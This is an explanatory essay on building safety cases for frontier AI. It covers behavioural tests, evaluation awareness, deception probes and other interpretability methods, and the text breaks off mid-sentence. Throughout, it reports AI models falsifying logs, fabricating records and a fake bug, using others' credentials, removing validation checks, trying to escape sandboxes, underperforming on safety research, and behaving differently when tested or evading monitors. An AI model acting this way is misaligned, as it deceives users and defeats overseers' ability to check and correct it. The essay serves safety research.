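# Combining interpretability with other methods in an AI safety case

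## Safety cases and the idea of a portfolio of evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers write them for nuclear plants, aircraft and railways. Since about 2024, governments, academics and AI companies have been trying to work out what one would look like for a frontier AI model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. The evidence could come from tests of what the model does, studies of the computations inside it, records of how its developers trained it, and the safeguards around it in use. Each of these sources has gaps. A safety portfolio is a set of different methods, each providing evidence or protection, that a developer combines in one safety case so that the conclusion does not depend on any single method.

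The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines a safety case in much the same way, and ties the argument to a particular training or deployment context. It also cites the older definition in the UK Ministry of Defence's Standard 00-56, which adds that a body of evidence must support the argument and that the case must be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid". Context matters because the same model might be safe answering questions in a browser and unsafe with write access to a company's servers, so a safety case for the first use would not cover the second.

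Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into four parts:

- The scope is the range of conditions under which the case holds: which model, with which safeguards, open to whom, and for how long.
- The objectives spell out what "safe enough" means, for instance a ceiling on the yearly probability of a given amount of harm.
- The arguments explain why the evidence is reason enough to think that the objectives are met.
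- The evidence is the observable facts underneath: test results, expert judgements, proofs, records of procedures.

A safety case assumes that the system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. The argument has to be about outcomes, because a model can be tested with the best available methods and still be dangerous. For the maximum acceptable risk, Buhl and colleagues use one in ten million per year for an event that kills a thousand people or more, while *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) mentions 0.1% for a catastrophe over the whole period of deployment. Both figures are only illustrations, but the gap between them gives some idea of how unsettled the acceptable level of risk is.

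The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a critique of AI safety cases by safety assurance specialists. Many industries had tried to assure safety by following fixed design rules. After a string of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules gave companies little reason to examine the safety of a whole system. Safety cases then spread to petrochemicals, transport, defence and aerospace. Their record is mixed. After the crash of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave proposed replacing them with "risk cases", so that reviewers would look for ways the aircraft could fail. Engineers use the term "paper safety" for a case that approves a decision without scrutiny. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that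 safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do.

Safety cases are harder to build for AI because its behavior is less predictable. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that classical cases rely on predictable components, which engineers design to a specification and which give the same output for the same input. Nobody writes a specification for everything a large language model can do, and developers find out much of it after training. This is one reason why OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) treats safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

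### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

Claims, arguments, evidence (CAE) is a notation that links each claim to the reasoning and the evidence that support it. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, and an argument is the rule that takes a reader from the evidence to the claim. A defeater is a specific reason why a claim, or the step from evidence to claim, might be wrong. Here is a small invented case about a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits software on its own:

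- Claim: the agent will not plant hidden security flaws in the company's code.
- Argument: an agent disposed to plant flaws would do so in at least some of a large number of realistic tasks that gave it the chance.
- Evidence: reviewers read the agent's work on 2,000 such tasks and found no planted flaw.
- Defeater: the agent may have recognised the tasks as tests and behaved well for that reason.

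The defeater challenges the argument, not the evidence. The reviewers did find nothing in 2,000 tasks, but an agent that recognises tests could plant no flaws in those tasks and still plant them elsewhere. A different defeater, that the reviewers are bad at spotting flaws, would need a different answer, such as planting flaws on purpose and counting how many the reviewers catch. Writing the argument out as its own line makes these objections easy to find, but some people skip this step. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published template for basing the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack directly on test results, with no argument in between.

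In CAE, an "argument" is a single link between evidence and a claim. Buhl and colleagues use the word to mean the whole hierarchy of claims, as in Goal Structuring Notation, an alternative flow-chart format common in British military aviation.

### Inability, control, trustworthiness and deference

Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments a developer could make into four types and explain them by asking why a robber will not steal a diamond.

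- An inability argument holds that the model could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, as a robber who is an infant could not steal anything.
- A control argument holds that the model could not cause the harm given the restrictions around it, as a robber in jail cannot reach the diamond.
- A trustworthiness argument holds that the model would not cause the harm even though it could, as some people with every opportunity do not steal.
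- A deference argument holds that the model is safe because a credible AI adviser judges it to be, as an owner might take the word of the head of a security firm.

Inability is the easiest of these to argue today. A red team, a group whose job is to attack the system, lists ways the model or its users could cause a catastrophe. The team then designs proxy tasks, which are safe tasks that a model could do if it were able to carry out the dangerous ones. For example, setting up an online work account unaided might stand in for surviving and making money on the internet. Developers fine-tune the model on human demonstrations of these tasks to draw out any hidden ability. If the model still fails by a wide margin, it is probably too weak to be dangerous.

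The margin shrinks as models improve. Clymer and colleagues rate this kind of evidence "strong" for the confidence it can give and "weak" for how well it carries over to more powerful systems. They argue that a system able to do half of the economically valuable thinking in a large country could probably also earn money and copy itself across the internet. The coding agent has the same problem on a smaller scale. Customers pay for it because it understands large programs and can make subtle changes to them, and those are the skills needed to hide a flaw. At some point, a developer can no longer truthfully say that a coding agent good enough to sell is unable to hide one.

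Coulton (2025) reported for Bloomberg Government in December 2025 that OpenAI was planning as though new models could pose a "high" risk and that it would rely on layers of safeguards. OpenAI later withheld its model GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behavior, not a lack of ability. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave two reasons: the model was less honest with users about what it had done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission.

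Once a developer can no longer argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, it has to argue from how the model behaves or from what limits it. (Deferring to an adviser doesn't avoid this, since somebody must first show that the adviser is trustworthy.) A control argument is meant to show that the restrictions would prevent a catastrophe even if some models or users were looking for the best way to cause one. A trustworthiness argument needs good behaviour in a wide range of tests, plus a reason to expect that behaviour to continue in use, which is harder to establish. Buhl and colleagues expect behavioural tests to become less reliable if models adjust their behaviour to pass, and suggest that safety cases may increasingly need evidence from inside the model or from its training. They also say that this evidence was immature when they wrote, and that the stakes will be higher by the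 time anyone has to depend on it.

### The methods in plain words

A behavioural evaluation, such as the 2,000 coding tasks, judges a model only by its outputs and actions. Its results depend on what the testers thought to try and on whether the model acts the same way when it isn't being tested. A model's recognition that it is being tested is called evaluation awareness. This recognition sometimes appears in the reasoning the model writes before answering, but when it is unstated, the transcript gives a reader no evidence of it. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI now recommends that developers track whether models recognise tests and set blocking thresholds for evaluation awareness.

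Interpretability is the family of methods that study a model's internal computations, and researchers call evidence from them white-box evidence. The raw material is the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it processes text. At any one point in the computation these form a long list, which can be treated as a vector *a* in a space of thousands of dimensions. Three terms build on this:

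- A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property, such as deception, from the activations. In the simplest version it computes a weighted sum, *w·a + b*, and raises a flag when the result passes a threshold.
- A feature is a direction in that space which tends to correspond to a concept. If *v* is the direction for "this code is insecure", then *v·a* measures roughly how strongly the concept is present.
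- Steering means changing the activations along a chosen direction, from *a* to *a + αv*, to see how the model's behaviour changes. The number *α* sets the size of the push.

A deception probe reads a model's activations without changing them, so it may detect something that merely accompanies deception in its training examples, such as a certain tone. Steering can show that a direction affects what the model does, because it changes the activations along that direction, although a large enough change will disturb almost any computation.

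One way to test whether a probe for deception works is to try it on a model trained to deceive. Researchers use the term "model organism", borrowed from biology, for a model they deliberately train to have a known flaw so that they can test detection methods on it. An alignment audit is an open-ended investigation of a model for hidden or unintended behaviour, and it may use any of these tools.

The model's history is also evidence, including the data it was trained on and the behaviour that training rewarded. Feakins and colleagues think that writers on AI safety cases neglect this history. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that a bird-strike test on its propellers is only one step among many. Training also affects how far the other evidence can be trusted. If developers train a model until a probe no longer detects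 deception, they may have removed the deception or only hidden it from that probe. They may therefore keep a held-out signal, which is a measurement not used in training.

### Three ways of combining methods

No single argument is yet strong enough to support a demanding safety case for a powerful model. Clymer and colleagues compare sixteen arguments, rating each for how soon developers could use it, how much confidence it could give and how well it would hold up for very powerful systems. None gets the top rating on all three. Interpretability appears in their list under both control and trustworthiness, but it is not among the three highest-ranked arguments. Many arguments can still be useful at "moderate" strength, which in their scheme means that several of similar strength might together reduce the risk enough. Arguments can be combined in quite different ways, however, as the example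 of a steam boiler shows.

Two methods can corroborate the same claim. A boiler operator can check a pressure gauge against a thermometer, because the temperature of saturated steam determines its pressure (180 °C corresponds to about ten bar). Similarly, if reviewers find no flaws in a coding agent's work and a deception probe detects nothing on the same tasks, both results support the claim that the agent plants no flaws. The reviews alone would still support the claim, but less strongly. How much the agreement strengthens the claim depends on whether the methods have a shared failure, a single cause that would make both wrong.

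One method can also check whether another is valid. A technician who connects the pressure gauge to a test rig at a known pressure learns whether to trust the gauge, but nothing about the boiler. AISI applies the same reasoning to red teams, whose failure to break a safeguard is weak evidence unless there is reason to think that they were capable and had an incentive to succeed. Interpretability can check behavioural tests in this way. The worked diagram of Feakins and colleagues includes evidence from using interpretability to look for signs that the model knew it was being evaluated, with the percentage left blank for a developer to fill in. Such evidence would bear directly on the defeater in the coding example. Other methods can also check interpretability, and AISI sketches cases in which interpretability is used to look for misalignment while a red team or other evidence supports its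 accuracy. Model organisms can provide this kind of support. A probe that catches a deliberately flawed agent has earned some trust, but its success there is not evidence that the agent on sale is honest. If a validity check fails, the evidence that depended on it may have to be discarded entirely, however many test results there were.

Finally, one method can limit the harm if another fails. A relief valve on the boiler opens at a set pressure whatever the gauge reads. For the coding agent, the equivalent might be a sandbox, an isolated environment it cannot reach out of, and a rule that a person must approve every change before it goes live. These measures support the claim that a planted flaw would do little damage, but they don't make the agent less likely to plant one. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) calls this approach defence in depth and says that the company relies more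 on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less certain how the model will behave. It also explains why several layers are needed. After OpenAI's agents were involved in a security breach at the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models.

The same tool can appear in more than one of these places. A deception probe might back up the reviewers before release, then monitor the agent in daily use and pause it whenever the probe's score gets too high. The probe then provides a piece of evidence and a safeguard, and both fail together if the agent can deceive without setting it off.

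## What behavioural tests can support

Behavioural evaluations are the usual starting point for a safety case, because anyone who can run a model can look at what it does. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) covers three ways of collecting this evidence. Alignment here means how reliably a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI runs models on fixed sets of tasks, monitors them during training and real use, and has AI agents try to make them misbehave. Each method supports a different kind of claim, and anyone who mixes them up in a safety case can end up claiming far more than the tests have shown.

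### Fixed evaluations

A fixed evaluation tests for a failure the developer already knows about. The developer writes tasks in which a model could fail in that way, runs the model on them, and counts the responses that break a written criterion. For instance, OpenAI's evaluations for its GPT-6.2 models check whether an agent gets around an explicit denial of access, or hides from the user what kept it from finishing a job. Because the tasks stay the same, OpenAI can give them to each new model and see whether an old problem has come back.

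Behavioural test results are most useful for comparing models. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes a good example from the GPT-6.2 system card (the safety report that OpenAI publishes alongside a model). The new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. A developer can act on this finding without knowing how often customers encounter such omissions.

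A fixed evaluation gives little information about failures that nobody has thought of. Developers can narrow this gap by building tests from real incidents. OpenAI did this after it paused internal use of a model designed for long tasks, and it reports that improving on the new tests led to safer behaviour in real use. However, developers can only build these tests from incidents that somebody has noticed.

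### How much a clean record proves

A safety case usually needs an upper bound on how often the model fails, not just a comparison. Tests that find no failures give a higher bound than many people would guess.

Suppose that a model fails each task with probability *p* and that the tasks are independent of each other. The probability that it passes *n* tasks in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were large, a clean record would be a lucky accident, so we can reject any value of *p* that makes a clean record less than 5% likely. The highest value left is the solution of

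(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p*, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after *n* tests without a failure, is about 3/*n*.

After 3,000 clean runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%, so there could still be up to about 1,000 failures in a million uses. For the coding agent in the earlier example, which had 2,000 clean reviews, there could be up to about 1,500. A single failure in *n* runs would raise the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*.

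Testing alone is impractical for showing that the risk of a catastrophe is low enough. Buhl and colleagues give an illustrative ceiling of one in ten million per year for an event that kills a thousand people. If an agent did a million tasks a year and any of them could cause such an event, the risk per task would have to stay below one in ten trillion. A developer would need about 30 trillion clean test runs to show that.

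Real test sets are often weaker than the formula suggests. A set of 3,000 runs might consist of 100 scenarios with 30 small variations each. If the model responds the same way to every variation of a scenario, there are effectively only 100 trials, and the bound is 3%. If reviewers catch only half of the planted flaws, the bound on the true failure rate doubles, because the test only bounds the rate of failures that reviewers would notice.

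The bound also assumes that tasks in use come from the same pool as the test tasks. Suppose that 1% of a coding agent's real work is of a kind that never comes up in testing, such as emergency repairs to a live system. The 3,000 clean runs contain no information about that 1%, and the agent could fail every time. The upper bound on its failure rate in use is then about 1.1%, eleven times the 0.1% given by 3/*n*.

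### Watching real use, and replaying it

Developers can make evidence more representative of real use by collecting it during real use. OpenAI tracks signs of misalignment while it trains a model by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well, and it also monitors the work that models do for its own staff. This monitoring can support a claim about how often a model does something with particular users, tasks and safeguards. It can also reveal failures that would be hard to imagine in advance. One agent switched off security alerts because it thought a user's instruction not to send Slack messages covered them.

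OpenAI lists several weaknesses. Monitors miss things, rare failures may take a long time to appear, and the company's researchers don't use models the way customers do. Safeguards that block an action also hide what the model would have done next. Another drawback is that the model is already in use by the time the evidence arrives.

*GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI's researchers noticed the model adding unnecessary steps and abandoning working solutions when they gave it safety research to do. In most of these sessions, the monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment. OpenAI then measured the difference using pairs of matched coding tasks, with one version presented as safety research and the other as capabilities work. Astra met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria under the safety framing and about 16% under the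 capabilities framing. Marcus Williams of OpenAI said that the company had no evidence that the underperformance was strategic.

Developers can also test a new model before release by replaying past conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took users' conversations with an earlier OpenAI model and removed identifying details. They kept each conversation up to a certain user message and had the new model write the next reply. An AI grader then checked the replies for 20 types of misbehaviour. The researchers used the share of bad replies to forecast the rate after release, and could later check the forecast against the actual rate. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series.

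In 12 of the 13 cases where the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by at least half, replay correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall. An older type of evaluation, built from prompts that had made previous models misbehave, was right in 7. But for GPT-5.4, replay did no better overall than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the last one. It did better for most of the behaviours whose rates changed a lot, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about.

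One forecast by Williams and colleagues was far too low. It concerned "calculator hacking", where a model uses its browser as a calculator and acts as though it had run a search. They predicted that GPT-5.4 would do this 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, but the actual figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of the error to differences between the replay setup and the live system, which may be fixable. Still, a safety case that relied on a tenfold margin would have failed.

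Replaying past conversations makes tests more like real use, but the number of conversations still limits how rare a failure the tests can detect. The researchers set their threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 0.003%, the value of 3/*n* for 100,000 clean conversations. They point out that replaying a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million. Old conversations also can't show how people will use abilities that the previous model lacked.

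Agents are harder to replay because they act on files and networks, and an untested model should not do that on live systems. Williams and colleagues therefore had another AI model simulate the agent's tool responses, giving it the original records, a copy of the code from the time, and read-only access to network services. A GPT-5.4 judge then tried to pick the real run from pairs containing one real and one simulated run. It chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

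### Audits by AI agents

If a failure is too rare to show up in a sample, a developer can search for it. OpenAI gives auditor agents a lot of computing power and lets them change a model's tasks and surroundings, adjusting each attempt based on how the model reacts. These audits have found models that used other people's credentials to complete a task, removed validation checks that blocked them, and tried to escape a sandbox to recover lost data. Some models made up replacement records and didn't tell the user.

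An audit is good at supporting claims that a behaviour can happen. One confirmed case is enough to show that a model will sometimes use credentials that belong to someone else. The audit can't show how often the model does this, because the auditor chose conditions that were likely to cause problems. Its findings can still be useful elsewhere in a safety case. For example, OpenAI turns confirmed findings into fixed evaluations and checks whether its safeguards would catch the behaviour.

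An audit that finds nothing is harder to interpret. The 3/*n* formula doesn't apply, since the attempts are neither independent nor a random sample of use. A failed search might be stronger evidence than thousands of ordinary test runs if the auditor is very good, but it is almost no evidence if the auditor is poor. As with AISI's red teams, someone has to show that the auditor could have found the problem, for instance by testing it on models with known flaws. OpenAI plans to make these audits a core source of evidence for its safety cases, so it will need a good way to measure how much its auditors miss.

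### When the model recognises the test

If a model can tell when it is being tested, its test results may not predict its behaviour in use, even when the tasks look realistic to a person. If it recognises 2,400 of 3,000 tests and behaves well in all of those, only the other 600 show how it behaves when it doesn't think it is being tested. If there are no failures in those 600, the upper bound on the failure rate in such situations is 3/600, or 5,000 failures in a million uses. If the model recognises every test, the results provide no upper bound for those situations.

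Many standard tests are easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues showed records of GPT-5.2's work to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from ordinary use. The copy labelled between 98.9% and 100% of the records from traditional evaluations as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. Much of this success came from obvious clues such as exam-style questions. The experiment shows what GPT-5.2 can work out when asked, not what it thinks about while working. In its reasoning during a set of tests for scheming, GPT-5.2 wrote 26.8% of the time that someone was testing its alignment, compared with 0.018% of the time in real conversations.

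A developer can't reliably discard all the tests that a model recognised, because a model doesn't always say when it recognises one. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) therefore treats stated awareness as a lower bound on actual awareness.

Newer models tend to notice more often that they are being tested. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI followed o3 through part of its training. The share of alignment tests in which o3 said it was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this part of the training contained no alignment tasks. The GPT-6.2 system card, as quoted by thezvi, reports more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. So if two generations of a model get the same score on the same test, the newer model's score may be weaker evidence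 of how it behaves in use.

### The metagaming study

OpenAI found a case where a model that recognised a test behaved worse than usual, rather than better as one might expect.

Metagaming is a term from tabletop games, where it means using knowledge from outside the game to decide what a character does. Schoen and Nitishinskaya use it for a model's reasoning about grading or oversight that is not part of the scenario it is given. This is broader than evaluation awareness. A model that follows an instruction only because a monitor might catch it disobeying is metagaming, even if it believes the user is real. A model can also metagame badly, by realising it is in a test but misjudging what the test rewards.

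OpenAI reports that models with high rates of metagaming respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. In the study behind this finding, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared six models' behaviour on a test called "Respecting warnings" with their behaviour in similar situations in anonymised logs from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool (described in Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan*, 2026). All six did worse on the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. In 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, depending on the model, they mentioned in their reasoning that they were being evaluated, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the real cases.

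The models' success seems to have depended more on what they thought the test was for than on whether they noticed it was a test. The success rate was 46.1% overall and 61.3% in runs where a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings. It was 22.8% in runs where the model thought the test was about resisting prompt injection, an attack that hides malicious instructions in material the model reads. The lower rate makes some sense, since a model that takes a warning for an attacker's trick has a reason to ignore it.

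These numbers don't prove that a wrong guess causes failure, because the runs that led models to guess wrong may also have been harder. Hsu and Arnesen say that they could match tests to real cases only roughly and that six models are a small sample. Their rates of awareness in real use are also far higher than those in OpenAI's other work. Schoen and Nitishinskaya, for instance, confirmed metagaming in only about 0.01% of a sample of internal Codex conversations. The rates probably differ because Hsu and Arnesen picked real cases that looked like their test, though the two studies also counted different things.

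Anthropic saw a more extreme version of the same pattern in a model it had deliberately trained on badly designed tasks. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes how the model refused to help with a terrorist plot when an ordinary user asked, but helped when researchers told it they were grading it and made the grader visible. If Anthropic had tested only in that way, it would have thought the model more dangerous to ordinary users than it was. A model that expected graders to reward caution could seem safer than it was. A developer who knows only that a model recognised a test therefore can't tell whether the score is too high or too low.

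### The argument that behavioural tests cannot be enough

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that no behavioural test can verify some safety claims. They looked at 21 laws, guidelines and similar documents and found that many now call for evidence of properties such as the absence of hidden objectives. Behavioural tests only cover outputs. A model that hides an objective during testing produces the same record as a model that never had one, so an outsider can't use the record to distinguish them.

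Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party can't reproduce the check, or if the evidence is the wrong kind to support the claim. A fragile claim may still be true. They also describe an "audit gap" between the model access needed to produce the evidence a law calls for and the access outside evaluators get. Their survey of the laws is the weaker part of the paper, since they checked only four of the 21 documents against the original text, but their argument about hidden objectives doesn't depend on the survey.

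In a test of whether o3 would falsify a log to avoid a penalty, Schoen and Nitishinskaya found misbehaviour in 95.2% of runs late in the training they studied, but in only 0.7% for the released model. Visible metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% over the same period. They say that the model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have learned to keep its metagaming out of its written reasoning, and the 0.7% score fits both explanations.

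In its study of warnings, OpenAI notes that the models that scored better on the test still tended to do better in production, so the test remained useful even though the models often recognised it. This is good evidence that evaluation awareness doesn't make tests worthless, but it supports only a ranking of the models, not an estimate of how often any of them fails. The gap between test and production ran from about 10 to 37 points, so a model that scored 50% on the test might respect warnings anywhere from 60% to 87% of the time in production. Showing that a model is better than the previous one therefore supports a safety case only if the previous one was safe enough.

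The reply also concerns a different sort of property, since ignoring a warning is a visible act that researchers can count in logs. They can't use production logs to check a test for hidden objectives in the same way, because a model waiting for a rare opportunity would look fine there too. Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for properties such as bias or a narrow capability, and say they would reconsider if evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release using behavioural evidence alone. Neither the study of warnings nor the replay experiments come close to showing that.

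Their argument is too strong in one respect, because it assumes that every model with a hidden objective would conceal it perfectly. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that half of such models would slip up during testing while the other half never would. A clean record is then evidence against a hidden objective, lowering the probability from 10% to about 5%. More tests of the same kind won't lower it any further, because they can't detect the models that never slip up.

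The value of a clean test record therefore depends on how good the model is at hiding things. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suggests measuring this by testing abilities such as noticing oversight and controlling what appears in written reasoning. By that measure, behavioural evidence is probably getting weaker. GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests, according to the system card that thezvi quotes.

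A developer can respond by claiming less. The 2,000 clean reviews support the claim that, on work like the test tasks, the coding agent's rate of planting flaws that reviewers would notice is below 0.15%. They don't show that the agent has no wish to plant flaws. Even the narrower claim holds only if the agent didn't behave differently because it recognised the tests, and the developer needs other evidence for that.

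## What interpretability can support

An honest coding agent and a deceptive one can have the same clean test record, but their internal computations may differ, and interpretability researchers try to detect that difference. They can train a probe to detect a property they choose in advance, split the activations into features without choosing a property first, or translate the activations into words.

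### How a linear probe works

Suppose that a developer wants a deception probe for its coding agent. It would go through these steps:

1. Collect transcripts and label each one *y* = +1 if it is deceptive and *y* = −1 if it is honest.
2. Run the model on the transcripts and record its activations *a* at one layer, meaning one of the successive stages of its computation.
3. Compute a score *s = w·a + b* for each transcript, and adjust the weights *w* and the constant *b* until deceptive transcripts score high and honest ones low.
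4. Choose a threshold *τ* using transcripts that played no part in the training. In use, the probe raises an alarm whenever *s* > *τ*.

For the third step, researchers usually minimise the logistic loss. *Telling FIBS* (2026), on probes for sabotage and deception, writes it as the average over all transcripts of

log(1 + e^(−*ys*))

A deceptive transcript adds about 0.05 to the loss if its score is 3 and about 3.05 if its score is −3, so the fitting mostly corrects confident mistakes.

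A probe's threshold sets the balance between missed deception and false alarms. Many papers report the AUROC instead of choosing a threshold. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive example scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. A safety case also needs results at a specific threshold, because a developer has to choose one to use the probe as an alarm. A probe can support the claim that, in situations like those in its test data, the alarm would catch a certain share of deceptive transcripts at a certain rate of false alarms.

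### Deception probes in numbers

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published the best-known result in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). They trained probes on Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B, using pairs of instructions to be honest or deceptive, and tested them on scenarios such as one where the model hides insider trading. At a threshold that gave 1% false alarms on ordinary chat, the probe caught 95–99% of deceptive responses. The AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999.

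An AUROC in this range doesn't guarantee such a high detection rate. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsification on records of Gemini agents at work and got an AUROC of 0.979. At a 2% false-alarm rate, the probe caught 56.8% of the records with falsification, and at 1% it caught only 18.9%. The false-alarm rate is also per turn, not per job. If an honest agent takes 50 turns and each has an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, about 64% of jobs will have at least one.

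The activations in this experiment came from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the Gemini records. The probe may therefore have detected what falsification looks like to a reader, which is useful for monitoring but isn't evidence about what was going on inside Gemini.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) argues that a good AUROC does not by itself show that an alarm is valid. A developer also has to decide what counts as one event and how to calibrate the threshold, and check whether the test conditions match those in use.

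### Probes against misuse in Gemini

Google DeepMind uses probes in its public Gemini products to catch users who ask for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes the tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash that informed this system. Cybersecurity experts wrote and labelled many of the prompts. The researchers weighted a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack because attacks are very rare.

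A long prompt contains many tokens (words or pieces of words), each with its own activations, so a probe has to combine many scores into one. The simplest method, averaging them, can hide a short attack. Suppose that 100 tokens of an attack score +10 each and the other 899,900 tokens in the prompt score −1. The average is −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. The probe that Kramár and colleagues chose takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest. They compared both probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, which they prompted to classify the same requests.

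| Prompts | Error | Averaging linear probe | Chosen probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests | False alarms | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions | False alarms | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Very long harmless prompts | False alarms | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Short attacks | Missed | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Very long attacks | Missed | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
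| Attacks spread over several turns | Missed | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Attacks disguised as stories | Missed | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

Even a 0.7% false-alarm rate is high when attacks are rare. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, a million requests contain 100 attacks. The chosen probe would catch about 91 of them and raise about 7,000 false alarms.

The probe is therefore more useful as a cheap first filter. It costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language model, because it uses activations that Gemini has already computed. Kramár and colleagues sent only the uncertain cases, about 8% of prompts, to Gemini 2.5 Flash and got a lower overall error than with either method alone, though the margins of error are wide. They also say that their techniques do little against attackers who adapt to the defence.

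These results could serve in a control argument as evidence that the safeguards would catch a given share of harmful requests. They aren't evidence about whether Gemini is honest, because the probes detect what a user is asking for.

### Sparse autoencoder features

A probe can only find what somebody thought to label. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that splits activations into features without any labels. In its basic form, it computes the strength of each feature *i* from the activations, then uses the strengths to rebuild them:

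*fᵢ* = max(0, *eᵢ·a* + *cᵢ*)

*â* = *b* + *f₁d₁* + *f₂d₂* + …

Here *dᵢ* is the direction of feature *i*, and *eᵢ*, *cᵢ* and *b* are other parameters learned in training. Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖*a* − *â*‖² plus a penalty *λ*(*f₁* + *f₂* + …). The penalty pushes most strengths to zero, so each activation is represented as a sum of a few features out of a very large number. A person or another AI model then reads the texts on which a feature is strongest and gives the feature a name, such as "insecure code".

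A feature's name is a guess about what the feature represents. To test it, researchers can steer the model along the feature's direction, *dᵢ*, and see whether its behaviour changes as the name suggests. If it does, the feature can support the claim that a concept is present in the model's computation and affects what the model does. Until then, the feature is mainly a lead for further investigation. A developer who wants to use a feature as an alarm also has to choose a threshold and measure its detection rate on labelled examples, as with a probe.

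### Reading activations as words

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduces the Jacobian lens, a method for translating activations directly into a list of words. A language model multiplies its final activations by a fixed matrix to score every token in its vocabulary, then uses those scores to choose the next token. The lens estimates which tokens an activation at an earlier layer would tend to make the model produce, immediately or later.

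The researchers take 1,000 prompts and calculate how a tiny change in the earlier layer would change the final activations at that position and all later ones. Each calculation gives a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian, and averaging them gives one matrix *J* for the layer. To read an activation *a*, they compute

*W* · norm(*J a*)

where "norm" rescales the vector as the model normally would, and list the tokens with the highest scores. When they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think about citrus fruit while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" came top at several layers, although the word wasn't in the sentence.

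Averaging over many prompts is meant to pick out concepts that the model could put into words. Gurnee and colleagues call the part of the activations that represents these concepts the J-space. They compare it to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists think makes information available across the human brain. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares it to the small part of our brain activity that we can describe and reason with.

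Researchers also tested whether the J-space affects what the model says. They asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and swapped the concept for another before it answered. The new answer was among the model's top five candidates in 59% of trials when they swapped only the J-space part of the concept, and in 5% when they swapped only the rest.

In safety audits, the lens has picked up signs of deception before they appeared in the output. Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in a codebase and decided to insert a fake one and report it as a discovery. "Panic" came up in the lens as it changed course, and "fake" as it wrote the word "add", before it had written anything that sounded deceptive. The researchers also tried two model organisms:

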